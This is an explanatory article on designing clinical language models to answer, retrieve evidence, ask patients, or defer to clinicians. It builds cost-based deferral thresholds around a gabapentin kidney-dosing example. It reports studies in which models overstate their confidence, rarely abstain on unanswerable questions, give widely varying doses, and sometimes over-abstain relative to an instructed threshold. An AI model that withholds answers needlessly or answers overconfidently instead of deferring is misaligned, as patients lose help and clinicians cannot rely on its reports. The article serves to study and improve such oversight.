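# When a clinical language model should answer, retrieve evidence, or defer to a clinician

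## What a clinical language model can do instead of answering

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to generate text. Researchers and health services now try such models on patients' messages, hospital records, written reports and diagnostic problems, and the models get some cases wrong in all of these tasks. Whoever builds or buys the system must therefore decide in advance what it should do with a case it may well get wrong. It can answer anyway, withhold its answer, look for evidence, ask for a missing fact, or hand the case to a clinician. Papers often use "abstain" and "defer" interchangeably, although the two create quite different work for a clinic.

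### One message, five ways to handle it

In a hypothetical case with real doses, a 74-year-old woman who weighs 65 kg has postherpetic neuralgia, the nerve pain that can follow shingles. She writes through her clinic's online portal that 300 mg of gabapentin three times a day is not doing enough and, without mentioning her kidneys, asks whether she may go up to 600 mg three times a day.

The omission matters because the kidneys clear gabapentin from the body. In the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Neurontin, a brand of gabapentin (revised April 2025), the usual ceiling for this kind of pain is 1,800 mg a day, exactly what she proposes. But the permitted range falls with creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood. The label recommends estimating it with the Cockcroft–Gault equation, which for a woman is

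$$\text{clearance (mL/min)} = 0.85 \times \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight in kg}}{72 \times \text{serum creatinine in mg/dL}}$$

Three plausible blood results give three different replies to the same message:

| Serum creatinine (mg/dL) | Estimated clearance (mL/min) | Daily range on the label (mg) | Her present 900 mg | The 1,800 mg she asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63 | 900–3,600 | within range | within range |
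| 1.3 | 39 | 400–1,400 | within range | too high |
| 2.0 | 25 | 200–700 | too high | too high |

To **answer** is to reply from what the model already has. A model that has learned the usual schedule will approve 1,800 mg, which is right in the top row and wrong in the other two. Chatbots can get kidney dosing wrong even when they are given the kidney data. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, OpenEvidence and Perplexity on three written vignettes about intensive-care antibiotics between July and September 2025. When one investigator repeated a prompt three times, the highest recommended daily dose was as much as eleven times the lowest. Only 37% of replies acknowledged any uncertainty. These problems were harder than the gabapentin message, and experts often give ranges for them, so the figures don't estimate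 how often a portal reply would be wrong. They do show that a fluent answer isn't necessarily reliable.

A model **abstains** when it withholds an answer, whatever happens to the case next. The woman reads that the system cannot advise on her dose. She avoids a bad recommendation, but she is still in pain, and if her creatinine is 2.0, she also keeps taking too much gabapentin.

To **retrieve** is to fetch documents or record entries and then reconsider the answer. The drug label would show the dependence on clearance, but her own clearance has to come from her record. *EHR-MCP* (2025), an evaluation of language models connected to hospital records, includes a similar task for antibiotic dosing. The model should recognise that the calculation needs age, sex, weight and creatinine. It should take the first two from the prompt, fetch the values of the others closest to the date in question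 from the record, and pass all four to a Cockcroft–Gault calculator. The date matters for the woman too, because the equation works only while kidney function is stable and a two-year-old blood test may not reflect her current kidney function.

The model can **ask** for a missing fact about the patient before deciding. A patient taking gabapentin probably does not know her creatinine, but she may know that she has kidney disease, and she is the best source on whether the drug already makes her dizzy. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark that pairs simulated conversations with data from real hospital records, gives the model tools for searching the record and for interviewing the patient, and tests how it chooses between them. The simulated clinician can ask whether metformin, a diabetes drug, needs adjusting for the patient's kidney function, but is not allowed to supply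 the kidney result, so the model has to find it.

To **defer** is to pass the case to a clinician, who then decides. Her message goes to a nurse, pharmacist or prescriber, sometimes after the model has tried something else. Suppose the model retrieves a recent creatinine of 2.0. It now has good reason to think 900 mg is too much, but under the label any reduction should be gradual, over at least a week, and a prescriber has to arrange that.

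### Somebody still has to deal with the case

Before the current chatbots, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argued in *Second opinion needed* that a medical model should be able to withhold a prediction and answer "I don't know", as a physician does when taking an unusual case to a colleague. They pointed out that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to do this.

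Kompa and colleagues refitted a simple heart disease risk model on 1,000 resampled versions of a public dataset and compared the risks it gave to two patients. The average risks were close, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. A system that reports only the average hides this difference. The researchers would flag the patient with the wider spread as needing more information before anyone made a clinical decision.

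The perspective article rightly notes that when a model answers "I don't know", someone has to receive that answer. A clinic then orders another laboratory value, or a human expert takes a second look, perhaps with the model's output still on the screen. The article also predicts that such models would earn physicians' trust, but it does not test this.

Many later evaluations left out the recipient of a deferred case. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) object that the common choice between deciding and abstaining merges cases that one more fact might settle with cases that need a clinician. They gave Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra three options (decide, ask, defer) on 50 synthetic patients, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available evidence. With all the evidence shown, Qwen still asked for more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and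 2% for GPT. A two-option test would have recorded both these futile requests and sensible deferrals to a clinician as abstentions. The models were given no sign that the evidence was complete, and asking meant picking one item from a list, so the experiment is weak evidence about conversation with a patient. It does show why designers should want each action counted separately.

Telling the patient to see a doctor is not deferral either, because it puts nothing in a clinician's queue and the patient still has to find an appointment. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) covers 908 replies by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 to 227 real patient queries. Fewer than 1% of the replies lacked both a disclaimer and a referral. Between 74% and 89% of each model's replies contained an explicit or urgent referral, so counting referrals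 as deferral would mean that these models defer most queries. The advice was more urgent for more urgent queries, which is useful.

A model that abstains without offering anything else may also withhold answers from the patients with the most reason to want them. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (2025), models often declined to give a number for the words doctors use to express probability, and they declined more often when the wording was anxious or the condition more severe.

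### Doubt and harm are separate reasons to withhold

*When silence is safer* (2025), a preprint review of abstention in health care, sorts the literature by why the model abstains. The model withholds a response because its confidence is low in uncertainty-driven abstention, and because the information could lead to harm in safety-driven abstention.

The gabapentin message is a case of doubt, which a blood result would resolve. If the woman had asked how to get extra gabapentin without a prescription, the model might have been able to answer accurately and still had good reason not to, regardless of any blood result or confidence score. Retrieval, questions and confidence thresholds are remedies for doubt, so a refusal policy needs its own rules and tests. A single "abstention rate" that combines the two is hard to interpret, because a model could raise it by refusing dangerous requests more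 often while guessing at doses as often as before.

*Know Your Limits* (2024), a general survey of abstention in language models, examines the problem from the perspectives of the query, the model and human values. Human values correspond roughly to the safety motive. Doubt can come from either the query or the model, and in the gabapentin message it comes from the query. A model could have memorized the drug's label and still be unable to answer correctly, because the message doesn't include the fact that determines the answer.

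### Coverage and selective risk

Most of the measurement in this field is based on selective prediction, in which the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of all cases that the model answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Their product is the share of all cases that the model answers wrongly, which Yang and Wu call the wrong decision rate.

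*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Google's medical model Med-PaLM, gave an early demonstration of a large language model withholding uncertain answers. The researchers tested Flan-PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter general model from which they had made Med-PaLM, on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. They sampled 41 worked answers to each question and measured confidence by how many agreed on the same answer. As they required more agreement, accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose, reaching 82.5% when it withheld answers to 45% of the full set.

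Flan-PaLM answered 55% of the MedQA questions (its coverage) and got 17.5% of those wrong (its selective risk). Out of every hundred questions, it got about 45 right and 10 wrong, and withheld an answer on the other 45. When it answered every question, its accuracy was 67.6%. That figure came from 11 samples per question rather than 41, so the comparison is rough, but it implies that the model would have got about 22 of the 45 withheld questions right. In a clinic, sending those 22 to a doctor would be over-deferral, which means passing on cases the model would have got right. The 10 wrong answers are under-deferral, which means answering cases the model should have passed on. Singhal and colleagues used the word "deferring", though nobody received the withheld questions, and they called the analysis preliminary.

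The result may also not apply directly to patients' messages, because exam questions normally include the facts needed to answer them and patients' messages may not. All 41 samples could agree on 1,800 mg of gabapentin, since none of them would take the woman's creatinine into account.

Withholding even a few predictions can be worthwhile. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (2026), LLaVA-Med, a medical model that takes images as well as text, classified 1,000 scans and made 34 errors. A rejection rule withheld 18 predictions, 12 of which were errors, and missed the other 22 errors. Selective risk, the error rate among the remaining predictions, fell from 3.40% to 2.24% at 98.2% coverage.

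A low selective risk can also hide the errors that matter most. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) studies an endoscopy image classifier, not a language model, but the same arithmetic applies to both. On gastrointestinal images whose resolution had shifted, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when the classifier kept only the quarter of cases it was most confident about. Within that quarter, it still missed nearly four in ten abnormal images, because the gain came mainly from recognising normal ones. According to the study, the other three quarters, which contain most of the remaining abnormalities, must go to expert review.

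A threshold tests only the model, whereas learning to defer means training a rule that chooses between the model and another decision-maker by their expected errors. In the version that *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes for medical images, the rule also accounts for the burden of each deferral. This matters when a case is hard for everyone, because deferring to a clinician who would do no better than the model adds little but delay. Kompa and colleagues had already assigned abstaining a penalty between those for a right and a wrong answer, and a designer can derive the threshold from such penalties.

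A confidence threshold such as 90% is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Conformal prediction instead uses labelled past cases to give predictions a guaranteed error rate under stated assumptions. The basic guarantee is an average over patients, which Kompa and colleagues compare to quoting the average survival rate for a cancer instead of the individual patient's prognosis.

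### Where the choice comes up

In question answering, a model that abstains returns the question to whoever asked it. Much of the testing uses exam questions, on which *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that even highly accurate models often fail to abstain when uncertain. Diagnosis, the task in Yang and Wu's experiment, also allows for gathering more findings first. In record extraction, the model pulls facts out of clinical notes. Yang and Wu cite 2024 work by Swaminathan and colleagues in which a model could abstain from doubtful extractions. This leaves a field blank until a person can review it, a delay that is easier to accommodate than one in a patient's care.

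*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) proposes a "guided deferral" system, built on open-source language models, that classifies written reports by the disorder they describe. Reports the model is uncertain about go to a person, along with guidance from the model. The guidance may save time, but it can also lead to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. This risk arises in the cases where the model is least reliable.

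Message triage leaves little room for abstention, because every message needs a place in the queue. The prompt in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) offers four labels, from self-care to emergency referral, and tells the model to choose the higher-risk label when it is unsure between two adjacent ones. A message too vague to judge still gets the safest reasonable label, plus a flag for insufficient information. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) has the model judge which of two portal messages is more urgent, using a six-level scale that runs from a life-threatening problem to one that needs no further steps. A model unsure about the gabapentin message would still have to place it somewhere, and if it placed the message too low, the woman would wait longer for a reply.

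## Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

Suppose the model has drafted a reply telling the woman with nerve pain that she may go up to 1,800 mg of gabapentin a day. The clinic's system could send the draft, look up her kidney function, ask her a question, or pass the message to a prescriber. The standard method is to estimate the expected cost of each action, which is its average cost over many messages like hers, and choose the action with the lowest. The arithmetic is easier than estimating the inputs, which include the chance that the draft is wrong and a judgement about how bad a wrong reply would be.

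### Chow's rule

The rule began with machines that read printed characters. These machines could reject a character and leave it unidentified, which corresponds to abstaining in a clinic. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for rejecting a character and derived the tradeoff between errors and rejections under that rule.

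Write $p$ for the chance that the answer is wrong, $E$ for the cost of an error and $D$ for the cost of rejecting, and count a right answer as free. An answer then costs $E$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, which averages $pE$. A rejection costs $D$ every time. Rejecting is cheaper when

$$pE > D, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{D}{E}.$$

If an error costs 100 and a rejection costs 5, the model should answer only when its chance of error is below 5%, which means a confidence threshold of 95%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a clinic that finds "100" meaningless can instead ask how many rejections it would accept to avoid one error, which is twenty in this example.

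In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the same rule to language models that can hand a decision to a person. When an error costs four times as much as the person's labour, the model should act only if it is at least 75% confident. They prove that any other threshold costs more on average if the model's confidence is calibrated.

The exact value of $p$ often doesn't matter. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, it is enough to establish that the classifier's chance of being right is above 80%. The decision to answer is the same whether that chance is 88% or 96%.

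### Adding the clinician's own errors

Chow's $D$ has to cover everything that follows a rejection. In a clinic it helps to take one part out and price it separately, because the clinician who receives the case will sometimes get it wrong too. Let $q$ be the clinician's error rate on the cases the model passes on, and let $D$ now cover only the staff time, the patient's wait and any extra tests. Deferring costs $D + qE$, so the model should answer when

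$$pE < D + qE, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < q + \frac{D}{E}.$$

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove the equivalent result for two classifiers in sequence, which is that calling the second is best when its chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of calling it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju leave $q$ out because they treat the human's decision as correct. That is reasonable for predicting what a person would prefer, but not for choosing a dose.

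A clinician's mistakes may also be more or less harmful than the model's. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each decision-maker its own error weight and fixed fee. If clinicians' errors are half as harmful as the model's, for instance because a prescriber is more likely to notice and correct them, $q$ is halved in the threshold.

The threshold rises by the same amount as $q$. The next table uses illustrative values of $E = 100$, $D = 5$ and a 20% chance that the draft is wrong, so sending the draft has an expected cost of 20.

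| Clinician's error rate | Threshold on $p$ | Cost of deferring | Cheaper action for this draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5 | defer |
| 3% | 8% | 8 | defer |
| 15% | 20% | 20 | no difference |
| 20% | 25% | 25 | answer |

In the bottom row, the clinician is as accurate as the model, so deferring adds 5 to the cost without reducing errors overall. A policy that assumed a perfect clinician would set the threshold at 5% and still defer this draft.

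Deferring some messages can lower the expected cost even when the model and the clinician are equally accurate on average. Suppose the clinic receives equal numbers of routine and complicated messages. The model is wrong on 2% of the routine messages and 38% of the complicated ones, while the clinician is wrong on 20% of each, so both average 20%. Answering the routine messages and deferring the complicated ones has the lowest expected cost, 13.5, compared with 20 for answering everything and 25 for deferring everything. This advantage disappears if the clinician finds the same messages equally hard.

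So $q$ should be the clinician's error rate on the kind of case in question. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold on the model's confidence alone is enough when the second decision-maker's error rate is constant. The threshold can fail when the reference answers are so unreliable that neither decision-maker can beat chance, or when the second decision-maker is a specialist that does well on some cases and badly on others. Their decision-makers were classifiers, but a cardiologist who receives a dermatology question would cause the same problem.

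### When retrieving or asking is worth its cost

Retrieval has a cost too, which covers the computing, the delay and any fee for access. Call it $R$. Retrieval can return several results, and after each one the system can again choose the cheaper of answering and deferring. If result $s$ has probability $P(s)$ and leaves an error chance of $p_s$, retrieving is worthwhile when

$$R + \sum_s P(s)\,\min\{p_s E,\; D + qE\} \;<\; \min\{pE,\; D + qE\}.$$

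The right-hand side is the lowest expected cost the system can achieve by acting now. The sum on the left is the average cost of the best action after retrieval. Subtracting the sum from the right-hand side gives the value of information, which *The Last Expectation* (2026) defines as the expected reduction in decision cost from getting information before deciding. The system should retrieve when that value is greater than $R$.

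Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an error costs 100, a deferral 5 and a retrieval 1. The clinician is wrong 3% of the time, and the draft approving 1,800 mg has a 20% chance of being wrong. The system can retrieve the woman's last creatinine result. In 70% of such cases the result is reassuring, and the draft's chance of being wrong drops to 2%. In the other 30% it is worrying, and the chance rises to 62%.

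| Action | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.20 × 100 | 20 |
| Defer now | 5 + 0.03 × 100 | 8 |
| Retrieve, then answer if reassured and defer if not | 1 + 0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 8 | 4.8 |

Retrieving first is the best of the three options, although it doesn't make any draft more accurate. The average chance of error afterwards is still 20% (0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 62%). Retrieval helps only by showing which drafts to distrust. In the 30% of cases where the chance of error rises to 62%, the system can't just reverse its advice, because telling her not to increase the dose would be wrong 38% of the time.

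Retrieval can also improve the answer itself. If fetching the drug label cut the chance of error to 5% in every case, retrieving and then answering would have an expected cost of 1 + 5 = 6, which is also lower than the cost of deferring. If retrieval doesn't help separate the cases to answer from the cases to defer, it has to bring the chance of error below 7% to be better than deferring. This is the 8% threshold minus one point for the cost of retrieval.

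The model can also retrieve the document and pass it to the clinician. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let a policy choose both who decides and what information that person or model receives. They show that an expert who is a poor choice unaided can be the best choice when given the right information. If a creatinine result attached to the message cut the clinician's error rate from 3% to 1%, the expected cost of retrieving and deferring would be 1 + 5 + 1 = 7, compared with 8 for deferring without the result.

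Information that changes no decision has no value here, however much it reduces doubt. *From Answers to Policies* (2026), a paper on teaching models to investigate faults, notes that an observation can rule out some explanations without changing which repair is justified. Suppose retrieval split the drafts evenly into one group with a 12% chance of error and another with 28%. Both are above the 8% threshold, so the system would still defer every draft, and retrieval would raise the expected cost from 8 to 9.

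The example depends heavily on the assumed 2% error rate. If many of the creatinine results are two years old, the drafts they seem to support might actually be wrong 15% of the time. The system would still answer those cases, and the expected cost would rise to 1 + 0.70 × 15 + 0.30 × 8 = 13.9, well above the 8 for deferring at once. Retrieving evidence first and deferring only the cases it doesn't support is better than deferring at once only if the true error rate among the supported cases is below about 6.6%.

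An overall accuracy check might not reveal this. If the worrying cases were wrong 32% of the time instead of 62%, the average across all drafts would still be about 20%, as the designer expected. The cost would still be 13.9, because the worrying cases go to the clinician either way.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) restates the classical result that information cannot hurt someone who is free to ignore it. A system that used the true 15% would ignore the reassurance and defer every case, so retrieval would add only its own fee, for a total expected cost of 9. The other 4.9 comes from relying on the false reassurance.

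The same rule applies to asking the patient, with $R$ replaced by the cost of a question, which includes her time, the delay before she replies and the chance that she never does. Asking is best when the cost of the question plus the expected cost of the decision after the reply is lower than the cost of the best immediate action. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives this condition for robots that can carry out an instruction, question it or refuse it.

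The value of asking a question has an upper limit. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models how people decide whether to ask, using the expected value of perfect information, which compares deciding now with deciding once all uncertainty is gone. If the system could learn for certain whether the gabapentin draft was right, it would send the draft in the 80% of cases where it was right and defer in the other 20%, at an average cost of 1.6. That saves 6.4 compared with deferring now, so a question that only checks the draft can't be worth more than 6.4. A question that also supplied the correct dose could save up to 8.

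The analysis so far covers only one step ahead. Derner's robot gets a single reply and must then act or refuse, and the models in Yang and Wu's experiment got one extra item of evidence before deciding or deferring. A system that can search the record, question the patient, and then search again has to work backwards from the last step, and it needs a credible estimate of $p$ at every branch. The formula assumes that we already know how informative each step will be, so experiments are needed to find out whether models choose well between searching and asking in practice.

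### The same rule in medical decision-making

Doctors have used a version of this reasoning for decades. In the basic threshold model, a doctor treats when the chance of disease is above

$$\frac{\text{harm of treating a healthy patient}}{\text{harm of treating a healthy patient} + \text{benefit of treating a sick one}}.$$

Here, a wrong draft corresponds to the disease and deferral to the treatment. Deferring a correct draft wastes $D + qE$, or 8 in the worked example. Deferring a wrong one saves $E - (D + qE)$, or 92. The treatment threshold is therefore 8/(8 + 92) = 8%, the same as $q + D/E$. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extended the medical model to treatments that sometimes fail. The clinician's error rate corresponds to the treatment's failure rate in that model.

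In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the case where the doctor can also order a test. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests only between them.

Retrieval is the test in the worked example. The figures there imply that a creatinine result raises the alarm for 93% of wrong drafts and about 14% of right ones. If those two rates stay the same for easier and harder messages, the cost of retrieving first is

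$$1 + 8\,[0.93p + 0.1425(1-p)] + 100 \times 0.07p \;=\; 2.14 + 13.3p.$$

Answering at once has an expected cost of $100p$, which is lower than the expected cost of retrieving when $p$ is below about 2.5%. Deferring at once costs 8, which is lower than the expected cost of retrieving when $p$ is above about 44%. Between those values, the system should retrieve. Low-cost, informative retrieval therefore replaces the single threshold of 8% with a wide band, and fewer messages should get an immediate answer or an immediate deferral. If retrieval cost 5 instead of 1, the band would shrink to between 7% and 14%.

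The decision rule for Derner's robot has the same three regions. Under the costs in his main setting, when an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot acts if the probability that it is clear is above 18/19, refuses if that probability is below 2/5, and otherwise asks.

The band calculated above is probably too narrow. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that Pauker and Kassirer's derivation treats every test result as either positive or negative. Many tests give a graded result, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this leads to too little testing. Creatinine is also graded, so a good policy would require a more reassuring value when the patient's message already looked risky.

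### What the rule assumes

**Calibrated probabilities.** If a model understates its chance of error by ten points, an 8% threshold lets through drafts with a true error chance of up to 18%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of this bias, in either direction. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the loss from a wrong choice equals the distance between the true chance of error and the threshold, so a small mistake near the threshold adds little to the expected cost. Answering when the true chance is 9% adds one unit compared with deferring, while answering at 40% adds 32.

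Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may not be enough to make it abstain when it should. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models exam-style questions with stated penalties for a wrong answer of between 0.1 and 100 times the reward for a right one. The models still answered almost everything. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. But because the models' stated confidence was far too high, every score was still negative, while a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero.

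DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. With no costs stated, GPT-5-mini tended to act rather than escalate once its accuracy was above about 53%, while GPT-5-nano's threshold was about 91%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as escalating raised its share of cost-optimal decisions only from 62% to 64%. With extended reasoning also switched on, the share reached 79%. The models were told how accurate their predictions were likely to be, but a clinical model won't have that information.

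Models can also abstain too often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items when the instructed threshold was 10%.

It is therefore safer to have ordinary software apply the threshold to a measured probability. Derner did this with Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B on written household instructions for robots. The average loss was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for prompted models and an unguarded agent. However, Derner fitted the probabilities on 432 labelled instructions that the prompted models never saw, so the improvement isn't due to the arithmetic alone. Keeping the costs separate from the probabilities also lets a clinic revise $E$ without refitting anything.

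The designer has to put a fall caused by too much gabapentin, another week of pain and ten minutes of a nurse's time on the same scale. A single error cost $E$ also hides how much errors differ. Suppose a trivial error costs 10, a serious one costs 1,000, deferring costs 5, and the clinician makes no mistakes. A reply with a 15% chance of a trivial error has an expected cost of 1.5, and one with a 2% chance of a serious error has an expected cost of 20, so the model should send the first but not the second. A threshold on $p$ alone would favor the second, so the designer needs a separate probability for each kind of error, or at least a separate threshold for each kind of message.

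The designer's definition of an error can cause a related problem, double counting. *The threshold model revisited* warns that the classic model counts health outcomes twice when they are part of the definition of a disease. Similarly, the designer counts harm twice if "wrong" means "harmed the patient" and the designer has also lowered $E$ because most mistakes do no harm. The paper also criticizes the original model for leaving out the decision-maker's values. Derner says that his costs state a preference and are not estimates. The same is true of any $E$ a clinic picks, so it matters who picks it.

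Some clinics will not want to state how many deferrals one error is worth. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) acknowledges that rejections and errors are difficult to weigh against each other when they are measured in different units. It proves that setting a target error rate, or a target share of cases to answer, leads to the same kind of policy, which is to reject any case whose expected error is above some level. A target spares the clinic an argument over how many deferrals an error is worth, but the resulting threshold still implies such a number. A clinic that settles on an 8% threshold, with clinicians who are wrong 3% of the time, is behaving as if one error were as bad as twenty deferrals.

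**Independent cases.** The rule calculates the expected cost of each message separately. This works even when errors are related, because their expected costs still add up. If an outdated label in the document store gives two hundred patients the same wrong dose, the rule still holds as long as two hundred errors are two hundred times as bad as one. Most clinics would probably consider them worse than that, and a cautious clinic would want to limit how many similar answers the model can send before a person checks some of them. Deferred cases affect one another more directly because they wait in the same queue.

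The rule can easily allow the cost of deferral, $D$, to vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out Chow's rule with a rejection cost that depends on the case, and the comparison is otherwise unchanged. A message that arrives at two in the morning can have a higher $D$ than one that arrives at noon. But $D$ also depends on how many other messages the model has deferred, since each one lengthens the wait for the rest, and this is harder to account for. If $D$ rose from 5 to 20 on a busy day, the threshold in the worked example would rise from 8% to 23%, and sending the draft with a 20% chance of error would have a lower expected cost than deferring it.

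A clinic can cap the number of deferrals instead. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, capping the share of cases deferred is equivalent to setting a fixed cost $D$ for each deferral. But the $D$ that keeps a prescriber's list to forty messages is low on a quiet afternoon and high on a Monday morning. With a single $D$ between the two, the model would defer too few messages on the afternoon and too many on the Monday.

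## Measuring how likely an answer is to be wrong

The decision rule requires an estimate of the chance that a draft is wrong, and language models do not reliably supply one, so the designer has to derive it from some signal. The designer can give the model an "I abstain" option, ask it how sure it is, or read the probabilities it assigns to its words. The designer can also sample several answers to the same question, train a classifier on the model's internal activity, or count how many answers a conformal method keeps.

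### Ranking and calibration

A confidence signal can make two kinds of error. It makes a ranking error when it scores a wrong answer higher than a right one, and a calibration error when its score doesn't match how often the model is right at that score.

Suppose a model states 99% confidence on some drafts, 95% on others and 90% on the rest, but is right 96%, 80% and 50% of the time, respectively. It ranks the groups correctly but overstates its confidence. With the 8% error threshold from the gabapentin example, the system would send every draft with a stated confidence above 92%, including the middle group, in which one draft in five is wrong. A clinic could discover this by checking a few hundred drafts and fix the policy by raising the cut-off to 97%.

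A model that assigns 80% confidence to every draft and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence cut-off can separate its correct drafts from its incorrect ones.

A threshold calculated from the consequences of each decision therefore needs calibrated probabilities. If the threshold is instead tuned on local cases, the confidence scores only need to rank answers well by how likely they are to be wrong, because the local cases show how often answers at each confidence level are wrong.

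### An option to abstain

The easiest signal to obtain comes from adding an option such as "I abstain" to the list of answers. This works with any model, but the model either abstains or answers, so the clinic has no threshold to adjust. The main problem is that models seldom choose to abstain.

In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) built the MedQAbstain benchmark from standard medical multiple-choice questions. They removed the correct option and added "I abstain", which they framed as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Every other option was wrong, yet state-of-the-art models rarely abstained, even when they were shown only the options and not the question. The hidden-question result is stronger evidence of a failure to abstain, because a model that can see the question may be choosing the least bad answer,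 as a student would, but without the question it can only guess.

In MedAbstain, Machcha and colleagues kept the correct answer in place. They made four versions of each question from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions:

- the original
- the original plus an abstain option in a random position
- the question without key details, which GPT-4.1-mini had picked out and removed
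- the question without those details, plus the abstain option

Adding the option to abstain made the models more uncertain and more likely to abstain, and it had far more effect than removing the details. There were exceptions, including GPT-4.1, whose uncertainty did not always rise. Larger models, worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning made little difference, so the most effective change tested is also the easiest for a designer to make. But the models' weak response to missing details is worrying for messages like the gabapentin one, where the whole problem is a missing fact.

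How often a model abstains also depends on how the option to abstain is worded. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open models, including the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, on two sets of exam-style questions and a set of difficult published cases from the medical journal JAMA. One experiment replaced the correct answer with one of three such options. On the JAMA cases, with three wrong answers also listed, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Random choice among the four options would give 25%.

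The differences between the three wordings matter to a designer, though Guo and colleagues treat them as interchangeable because each avoids a wrong answer. "None of the above" is a claim about the options, which a model can reach by eliminating them one at a time. "I need assistance" is the closest to deferral, and on average the models chose it least.

Guo and colleagues define a "humility deficit" as the gap between how often a model finds the correct answer when it is present and how often the model abstains when the correct answer is absent. The deficit grew with model size in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Step-by-step reasoning raised abstention by an average of 8.5 percentage points on one exam set, 4.0 on the other and 2.4 on the JAMA cases.

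How often doctors abstain is a rough guide to how often a model should. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine models marked five language models' answers to 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards. A rater could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain for lack of expertise.

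| Rater | Abstained on the easiest questions | Abstained on the hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.68% | 13.74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.08% | 1.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.86% | 3.62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.26% | 7.50% |

As a marker, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus 87.8% of the time on a core set of 200 questions, compared with 88.3% for a typical physician. But it never abstained in 19,000 ratings, so abstention could not be used to find its wrong ratings. The two smallest models abstained most often and agreed with the physicians least. Their abstentions also had little to do with difficulty, so a high abstention rate alone is poor evidence of caution.

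The comparison is slightly biased in the physicians' favor because they also rated the difficulty. A doctor who doesn't know a topic is likely both to rate the question as hard and to abstain. The physicians also varied widely in how often they abstained, with the middle half abstaining on between 7% and 41% of the hardest questions.

### Stated confidence

With one line in the prompt, a clinic can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, then set a threshold on that number. The number tends to be too high, and it may not fall when the case is unfamiliar to the model. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models reported the same numeric confidence for patients unlike those in their training data as for textbook cases.

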